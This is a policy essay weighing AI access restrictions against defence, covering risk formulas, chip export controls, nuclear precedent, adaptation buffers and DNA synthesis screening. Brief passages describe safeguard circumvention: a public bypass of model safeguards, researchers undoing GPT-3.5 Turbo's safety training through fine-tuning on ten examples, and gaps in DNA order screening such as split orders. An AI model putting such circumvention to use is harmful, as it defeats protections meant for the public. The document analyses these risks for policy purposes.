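Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether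 the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of people who have access to a dangerous technology. Suppose that N people can use it and that each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. Each person then has a 1 − p chance of causing no catastrophe that year, and the chance that none of the N people causes one is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

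If p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 users and about 63 per cent with a million. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger p. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p for any technology of this kind.

| Users | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
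| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applied the same formula over many years and showed that the median time until the first catastrophe is roughly 0.7 divided by N × p. To estimate N for biotechnology, he counted the people who had published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them has a one-in-a-million chance each year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, the median survival time is 3.8 years, compared with 251 years if there are 2,755 such people.

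The 180,000 are people who might be able to use a technique that nobody has yet discovered. Sotos says that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He also counts only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it. Although weapon designs are fairly well known, he counts only about two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

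The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a blog reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes, as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". This is a fair criticism of p, which supporters of restrictions usually assume rather than estimate. It is less useful for judging a new technology, because a data series can't show the effect of something people have just begun to use.

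### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats users as independent and identical, although they are neither. If a million users have an average chance of one in a million because one is certain to attack and the rest never would, the risk is 100 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the table. Suppose instead that the users are alike but nobody knows whether the technology can cause a catastrophe. If p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the average is the same, but the risk falls to about 43 per cent.

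AI users are linked in a similar way, because everyone who uses a model depends on the same safeguards. If someone posts a reliable way around them, p rises for a million people on the same day, then falls when the developer fixes the fault. Commerce acted against Fable 5 over a reported fault of this kind.

The formula also implies that a modest restriction may achieve very little. With p at one in a million, cutting the number of users from ten million to five million lowers the yearly risk only from over 99.9 per cent to about 99.3 per cent. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how few of them it would take. By this reasoning, limiting a model to a few dozen vetted organisations could greatly reduce the risk, while a rule that merely inconveniences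 the public could barely reduce it.

Wider access also helps defenders. Sotos allows for this by treating the number of dangerous people as a balance between attack and defence, so a vaccine or a software patch lowers that number. Suppose opening a model to a million users lets defenders cut each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to a tenth. The total yearly risk is then 9.5 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent for 1,000 users without the extra defence. Defenders would have to cut each user's chance by a factor of 1,000 to bring the total back to 0.1 per cent.

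That comparison overstates the benefit of the restriction because it assumes that people without access can't cause the disaster. They may still be able to do so with an older model, a foreign one or a textbook. The relevant p is therefore how much access raises the chance of disaster, which only experiments on uplift can show.

### Watching the suppliers

If a few unknown people among millions are dangerous, a government can try to watch everyone or try to control something the dangerous people all need. Bostrom describes a possible system for watching everyone, in which each person would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would scan the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost about a trillion dollars for the whole world, and everyone would lose their privacy. Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh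 the dangers.

He also describes a much cheaper measure that would work for some risks. Researchers increasingly need custom-made DNA, but a machine that makes it could also help somebody build a virus. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to own these machines and sell DNA to researchers. Inspectors could then visit those companies and ignore most biologists. The register of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens also limits the number of places to inspect.

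Advanced chips are the usual candidate for a chokepoint in AI. Barnett points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. He wants governments to use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated. He also wants them to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres, where officials can find the chips.

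Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), from the same institute, argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that controlling a few key inputs now could spare people greater intrusion later. If dangerous models spread before these controls are in place, governments would have to monitor ordinary computing, perhaps including home computers. People who care about privacy may therefore have a reason to support chip controls, provided they believe governments would otherwise resort to such monitoring.

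Controls at a chokepoint can still fail if approved buyers pass the goods on. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Warren treats Nvidia as proof that technology companies can't police themselves. Her remedy includes tagging every exported chip.

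Tagging is the least technically certain part of the plan. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of the tools that a halt on dangerous AI would need. They rated tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors highest and hardware that reports a chip's location lowest, which by their definition meant it lacked even working prototypes. Opponents of the bills agree that this technology is unproven. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, quotes the chip industry's objection that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

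### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of chokepoints cite nuclear weapons most often. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries do, and Bostrom notes that no terrorist group or other private body is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. He gives part of the credit to treaties and nonproliferation efforts.

Suppliers made some of those efforts. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on rules for what they would sell and on what conditions.

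It is harder to tell how much this restraint achieved. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that countries that had received sensitive help, such as assistance with a uranium enrichment plant, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that had not. This suggests that refusing such help slows proliferation. But suppliers may have chosen to help countries that were unusually determined to get the bomb, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the help.

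The nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp is more sceptical of supplier controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that many developing countries could now build simple gas centrifuges without foreign help, because their engineering has improved while the basic machine has stayed much the same. If he is right, supplier controls will be less effective in future than they were in the past, and there are few nuclear states in good part because governments decided they didn't want the weapon.

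The history of nuclear weapons supports controls on materials more than it supports secrecy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Bostrom cites historical work suggesting that without spies, the Soviets would have needed only another year or two. Perfect secrecy about the American design would therefore have delayed a large state only briefly. The need for plutonium or enriched uranium has kept bombs out of private hands for eight decades, even though the general principles became public knowledge in that time.

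Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons say AI has no equivalent of fissile material. A second bomb requires several more kilograms of uranium or plutonium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Bostrom himself says restricting materials fails when the ingredients are already widely available.

Barnett answers that the scarcity comes earlier, when a model is trained. He says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips. Few organisations can assemble that many, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Large-scale training therefore resembles uranium enrichment, since both are costly industrial steps that inspectors can find.

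The comparison with uranium enrichment fails once training is over. A few chips can run the finished model, so one training run could in principle supply the whole world, which no enrichment plant could do. Chip controls may stop a rival from building a dangerous model, but they do little about one that somebody else has already built and published. Barnett accepts this, and argues for preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models because restricting their use afterwards would be much harder.

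Even training may not remain a chokepoint, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett reports estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, ten chips could train an equivalent in the same amount of time in a little over eight years at the slower rate, or just over two at the faster rate.

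As a remedy, Barnett proposes also restricting research into more efficient training, with officials tracking and interviewing leading researchers. That would restrict knowledge, which makes it much closer to the rules on nuclear secrets than to an export licence for a machine. Someone who supports chip controls could reasonably oppose it.

China's growing chip output also weakens the chokepoint. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, though these figures don't measure how powerful the chips are.

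### Time for defenders

A restriction that is certain to fail eventually can still be worth having if defenders use the delay to prepare. Bostrom calls this idea differential technological development. Even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, the order matters, and it is better for a vaccine to come before the virus it stops. He recommends slowing dangerous work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring disease outbreaks.

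Sotos gives a way to estimate how much time defenders have. If 10,000 people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk would reach 1 per cent after about ten years. Restricting the number to 1,000 would keep the risk over the same decade to about 0.1 per cent. If scientists developed a complete defence by the end of the decade, the restriction would have prevented nine-tenths of the risk, even if it then failed.

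How much time defenders need depends on the threat. To fix a newly found software flaw, a company has to write a patch and get its customers to install it, which can take days or months. For an engineered virus, Sotos lists the steps as detecting the attack, identifying the agent, and then developing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses. The 30 days of government access in Executive Order 14409 might let officials warn the makers of a vulnerable web browser, but would do almost nothing for people who need a new vaccine.

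Delay also helps only if defenders can use the technology in the meantime. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a model that the public could not use, whereas the shutdown that followed Lutnick's first letter held back defenders as well as attackers.

Some campaigners also want to give legislators time. AP quotes Phil Aroneanu, who believes a pause would let Congress write better laws. The group he runs, Irreplaceable, advocates halting all frontier AI development. That would go far beyond any existing access restriction, and it would also stop the development of AI tools that defenders might want.

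Bostrom recognises that delay doesn't solve every problem. If attack keeps its advantage over defence no matter how long people work on defence, delay only postpones the disaster. The extra years still have some value to the people who live through them, but a government would need another plan for when those years end.

### Restoring a repealed law

The last argument for keeping the restrictions is that Congress can still repeal them later if they turn out to be unnecessary. If it repeals a restriction that turns out to be necessary, it has to pass a new law, which may take years.

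*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that governments should build up their ability to regulate AI now so that they can respond well later. According to LawAI's summary (2026), the argument assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what its abilities or dangers will be, that the government will have to oversee such a technology in some form, and that building competent institutions takes years.

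Winter and Bullock only partly agree with people who want to keep every restriction. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term and to concentrate on legal powers, expertise and sources of information. In a July article, Bullock (2026) contrasts this approach both with industry self-regulation and with holding back frontier models until their developers can prove them safe. His position supports keeping the powers in ECRA, but gives much less support to using them against a particular model without strong evidence.

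Congress can be slow. It took 17 years to replace the Export Administration Act after it expired. Lobbying can also defeat a new restriction. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop Banks's proposal to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Barnett expects such resistance to grow as companies become richer, investors commit more money and the public comes to depend on AI.

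The executive branch can move much faster under an existing law, as Commerce did against Anthropic in June. If officials lift one control but the statute survives, they can usually put the control back. The argument that restrictions are slow to restore therefore applies mainly to statutes and to institutions such as the inspectorate for pathogen laboratories, whose staff would find other jobs if it closed. It applies less to a single licence requirement, unless people buy or copy something that nobody can recover while the requirement is lifted.

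Barnett adds that governments may not notice when they lose the option. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, this reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time, so it depends on his claim that the measures he proposes would impose a relatively small burden today.

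### When keeping a law is worth the cost

Keeping a law for another year is worthwhile if c is less than h × L, where c is the cost of keeping it, h is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a disaster that year, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. To use illustrative figures, if the law costs $5 billion a year and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the law must lower the probability by more than 0.5 percentage points.

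Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in three months from selling less advanced chips to China. A full ban on such sales might cost the company almost $10 billion a year in revenue. The loss to the economy would be smaller, because Nvidia would save the cost of making those chips and could sell some of its output elsewhere. The loss would be larger if customers in China switched permanently to Chinese suppliers, a concern raised in Townhall.

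The formula for a few bad actors can give a value for h. Suppose a law keeps the number of users at 1,000 when it would otherwise be 10,000. If p is one in a million, the law lowers the yearly risk by about 0.9 percentage points, which is worth $9 billion and justifies the $5 billion cost. If p is one in ten million, the benefit falls to about $0.9 billion and the law isn't worth keeping. Two people who agree on everything else could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about p, which neither can measure.

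A very large L can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that building superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". For someone who includes human extinction in L, even a tiny h justifies almost any restriction. But the same reasoning would support a law against any technology that someone can imagine causing extinction, so the estimate of h still needs evidence.

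The one-year rule also omits the value of preserving a choice. Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster, which the law would prevent entirely; otherwise it is harmless. The law costs $5 billion a year, and after one year everyone will learn whether the technology is dangerous. The law's expected benefit in the first year is only $2 billion, so under the one-year rule it should be repealed.

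The answer can change over five years. If Congress keeps the law for a year and then repeals it unless the technology proves dangerous, the expected cost is $9 billion: $5 billion for the first year, plus a 20 per cent chance of paying another $20 billion. If Congress repeals the law now and can't restore it within the five years, the expected cost is about $10 billion, a 20 per cent chance of losing $10 billion a year for five years, so keeping the law is slightly better. But if Congress could restore the law after one year, repealing it now would be better, with an expected cost of only $6 billion.

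The result therefore depends on restoration being slow, as supporters of the restrictions say it is, and on Congress repealing the law if the technology proves harmless. If Congress would keep the law for all five years regardless of what it learned, keeping it would cost $25 billion, two and a half times the expected loss from immediate repeal.

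## The case for repeal, or for defence instead

Many critics doubt that restrictions on AI lower the risk enough to justify their drawbacks. Some want governments to repeal existing rules and pass no new ones. Others accept that AI could help a few people do enormous damage, but expect the dangerous abilities to spread whatever laws are passed. They would rather governments focused on defences.

### Controls and determined states

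A government that badly wants a technology can steal it, smuggle it or develop its own version. In January 2025, more than two years after the United States restricted chip exports to China, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) concludes that export controls can't by themselves prevent highly capable models from emerging. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws a similar lesson from nuclear weapons, which spread despite a treaty against them.

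Supporters of controls reply that slowing the spread still has value. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. DeepSeek also trained on chips that Nvidia designed to fall just within the first American limits, so its success partly reflects a loophole that the Commerce Department closed in October 2023.

Many restrictions also aim at individuals and small groups, who can't run a national weapons programme. A rule might keep a technology from them even if it could never stop China. This reply works well for plutonium but less well for AI, because foreign developers can publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Once one of them catches up and publishes, anyone who downloads the model has the capability, including the people the restriction was meant to exclude.

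### Users who go elsewhere

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned that restrictions could push AI use elsewhere. If governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI through informal channels, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk would stay much the same.

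Barnett's most concrete indicator is a smuggling network that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 it had broken up. The department said the network had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. The case shows that people evade chip controls, but not how much smuggling there is compared with the sales the controls prevent. At roughly $30,000 per chip, $160 million buys about 5,000, half the lower of his two figures for training a frontier model. A country would need many such networks to supply a competitive AI industry.

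Gomes also points to the growth of open models. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million, and free programs such as Ollama let people run compressed versions on home computers, where no company monitors them. These facts suggest that a restriction would be very hard to enforce, but they don't show displacement, because no law had driven people to download the models.

A survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. Some employees apparently ignored the bans, but a workplace rule carries no criminal penalty. The survey also doesn't show how many employees obeyed, and the bans may still have changed what those employees did.

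The last indicator is the concentration of computing. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the graphics chips that AI needs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. A Brazilian ministry that could never train its own model can download an open one and adapt it. Users like this would lose most from a restriction on open models, but we can't infer from the concentration of computing whether they would turn to something more dangerous.

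To establish displacement, someone would have to compare what people used before and after a restriction. Commerce's letter to Anthropic, two months after the paper appeared, would allow this comparison if anyone recorded what Fable 5's customers used afterwards.

Gomes's argument about safeguards is stronger. He cites researchers who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by using the company's own customisation service to train it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that safeguards will survive. Still, OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit or close the service. Neither would help if it had published the weights, because people could then customise the model without the service.

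He also concedes that access limits, licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. But he argues that displacement may cancel out the gain where users have no supervised alternative. He wants that alternative to be open models running on governed chips, which would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines and check in periodically with an authority. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its functions.

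That is also an access restriction, applied to the machine instead of the model. Much of the technology is not ready yet. Secure hardware can already protect small models, but it relies mostly on ordinary processors. In one test that Gomes cites, graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors.

### The case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which published its models' weights, wrote in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open models should be safer because more people can examine them. He added that businesses need models no supplier can take away, and that rival states could probably steal closed models anyway. He also argued that if everyone has similar AI, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check malicious users. Meta had a commercial reason to favour openness, since it didn't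 make its money by selling access to models.

The June shutdown strengthened the point about suppliers, because a company running an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected on the evening Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5. Openness also helps researchers, who can study the inner workings of a model whose weights they hold but can usually only send questions to a closed one. A government could give selected researchers access to restricted models, though this wouldn't help those who weren't selected.

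Zuckerberg's argument about large institutions is plausible for computer security, where a bank with better AI can find flaws in its own systems before attackers do. It is much weaker for biology, because a hospital's computing power doesn't make its patients immune to a pathogen.

### Selling chips to China

David Sacks, President Trump's former senior adviser on AI, objects to restrictions on grounds of national strength. After the action against Anthropic, he shared an article about China catching up with the United States. According to The National, he recalled that Trump had set out a year earlier to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export", and warned against abandoning that strategy.

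Supporters of exports assume that foreign customers will buy AI chips from somebody. They argue that if those customers buy American chips, their engineers learn American software and their money funds American research. If the US government blocks the sales, Huawei gets a protected market and can use the profits to compete everywhere else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

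Nvidia would earn billions from the policy it recommends, and a fall in its market share is evidence of harm to Nvidia, not necessarily to American security. The US government has also had a financial interest. Gomes notes that under an August 2025 arrangement, Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

Supporters of the controls answer that China set out to replace foreign chips years before the United States restricted them, so renewed sales wouldn't end that effort. Meanwhile, every chip sold immediately adds to China's computing power. Which argument is stronger depends partly on what the controls are for. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little clarity or agreement about this. The chips sold now matter most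 if the aim is to slow China's training of frontier models in the next few years, but Huawei's growth matters more if the aim is to keep the rest of the world using American technology.

### Who decides

Every access restriction gives somebody the power to decide who can use the capability. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, policy analysts who had supported Trump's earlier, lighter approach to AI, wrote that the action against Anthropic significantly escalated "the centralisation of control over advanced computation". Dean Ball, who helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan, called federal policy "increasingly draconian and opaque". The National reported that at least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the White House's cyber director about the decision. Some opponents also argue that the restrictions violate free speech.

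Favoured companies gain power as well. If only a few organisations may use the best model, they can find flaws, write software and develop products with it before their competitors. A large AI developer can also hire former officials to negotiate with Washington, which a start-up can rarely afford. Lawfare suggests that success in the June process may have depended on good relations with the government at least as much as on safety. It still expects some form of government review to be necessary. It also points out that rules about release miss dangers from models that companies use only internally.

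Part of this concentration would exist without any restriction, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A rule that covers only the largest models may not affect small developers at all. Supporters of the restrictions can also argue that the remedy for arbitrary officials is published criteria and a right of appeal. This is a much stronger defence of the pathogen rules, which already have both, than of the way officials handled Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

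### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the premises behind the restrictions. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that the only solution is to prevent wide access indefinitely.

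Her reason is that AI policies can have two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever systems are the most capable at the time. Training them keeps getting more expensive, so only a few organisations can do it and officials know where to look. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. The first model with that ability may be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

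Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because an AI model that can help someone engineer smallpox doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. Toner compares the problem to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

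Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. In that time, governments know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power and water companies to improve their security, get new defensive tools into common software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological threats, they could stockpile protective equipment, monitor for outbreaks and develop drugs that work against many viruses.

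In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had proposed much the same goal of reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread. They meant this to complement restrictions, not replace them.

Delay and preparation depend on each other. Suppose a frontier model can break into hospital networks, and 5 per cent of hospitals fix their systems each month. If equivalent models become freely available after 12 months, 40 per cent of hospitals will still be exposed. A restriction that adds six months cuts this to 10 per cent. If the hospitals do nothing until the attacks begin, the extra six months only postpone the damage.

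Toner therefore accepts temporary limits. She supports "limited, targeted nonproliferation efforts" that delay the wide availability of a dangerous ability. She also values the existing lag of months or years between companies' newest private models and their open equivalents. She thinks chip export controls could realistically limit how many organisations train frontier models, though they are useless against someone running eight chips in a basement. Better forecasting would also help by letting defenders start earlier. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens.

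Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Several threats might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience of that problem.

Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want only to delay open releases by a year or two while defenders prepare. In practice, she disagrees with them only a little. She disagrees more with Barnett, who wants to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models altogether.

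### Resilience

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies need years to build products and reorganise their work around it. They acknowledge that this offers little reassurance about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company. They rely on resilience to deal with misuse, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

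Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify preventing some releases. They consider a government action more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Lutnick's first letter did all three. The pathogen rules also burden innocent researchers, but Congress passed the law behind them, and did so after someone had mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001.

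Kapoor and Narayanan expect extraordinary measures to escalate as models become easier to copy. A government that still wants to prevent access would have to restrict open-weight models, then remote use of capable models, and perhaps eventually where researchers may work. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair question, since Barnett has proposed monitoring leading researchers.

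They also warn that relying on one chokepoint is brittle. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, a country that has neglected its other defences will suffer more harm.

Supporters of defence over restriction draw their main evidence from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and distributed patches faster. Some of the testing tools, called fuzzers, feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until it fails, and find far more flaws than people could by hand. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to the systems.

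This record is more encouraging for a large software company than for a small hospital that runs old programs and has nobody to update them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defence is harder still in biology, because vaccines take much longer than patches.

Some writers hope that AI will do much of the defending. *To defend against malicious AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag anything unusual and begin containing it before a person notices. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will come to resemble fraud prevention more than arms control. Banks catch a lot of fraud this way, but they accept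 some losses, which nobody could do with an engineered plague.

Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, would accept some limits. They call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree. When Executive Order 14409 was still a rumour, they wrote that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. They also say restricting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run".

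The main weakness of Kapoor and Narayanan's position is that governments may never build the defences. They describe the federal record on resilience as underwhelming, since resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas one official can impose a restriction with a signature. If Congress repealed the restrictions and then failed to pay for the defences, the country would have neither. Relying on resilience also leaves hospitals and taxpayers paying to guard against a risk that AI companies helped to create, though Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on those companies.

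### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA. This also restricts access, because a supplier can refuse to sell, but it applies to a physical step instead of a model. An AI model may help someone design a virus, but the design is harmless until someone makes the molecule. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check orders regardless of whether the idea came from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook.

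The customer sends the supplier a sequence in the four letters of the DNA code, and the supplier's software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the rule in the 2024 federal framework initially applied to each stretch of 200 letters. A stretch raised concern if its closest match was to a pathogen or toxin on the government's lists, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. Without this exception, the software would flag many ordinary genes that dangerous bacteria share with harmless ones.

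If screening software finds a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who heads a company that does this, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

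American guidance on screening was voluntary from 2010. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) called for federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

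Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers' identities, screen every order of 50 letters or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that such software has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

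A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

No federal law requires suppliers to screen orders from privately funded customers. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (S. 3741), would direct the Commerce Department to require this screening. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026 with support from Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists audits and civil penalties of up to $750,000. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version. California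 legislators have proposed a similar rule for their state, AB 1864.

DNA suppliers want a binding rule. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton names Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for mandatory screening in an open letter, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Both groups have an interest in such a rule. Suppliers that already screen would no longer lose orders to those that don't, and the burden would fall mainly on companies other than the AI developers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the risks.

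### Where screening fails

The largest gap in the November policy is that it does not cover private buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), drawing on a report in *Science*, describes other gaps that biosecurity experts have found. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that a terrorist could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. S. 3741 tries to deal with this by having suppliers help detect split orders without exposing customers' data. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can also alter DNA without ordering any. She adds that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back the many machines already in laboratories, but doesn't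 require them to.

Comparing sequences with known pathogens is less reliable now that AI can help someone redesign a sequence to keep its dangerous function without resembling the original. The 2024 framework was due to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions from 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that on 2 October the government still hadn't issued the guidance suppliers needed. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain both the list of dangerous sequences and the method of detecting them, but only if it gets the funding.

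A customer refused in the United States may also be able to order from abroad. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins is more optimistic about foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

Toner's argument about falling costs also applies to DNA synthesis. If benchtop machines become cheap and common, a rule that relies on monitoring a few suppliers will have to cover more and more places. S. 3741 itself describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a more comprehensive system.

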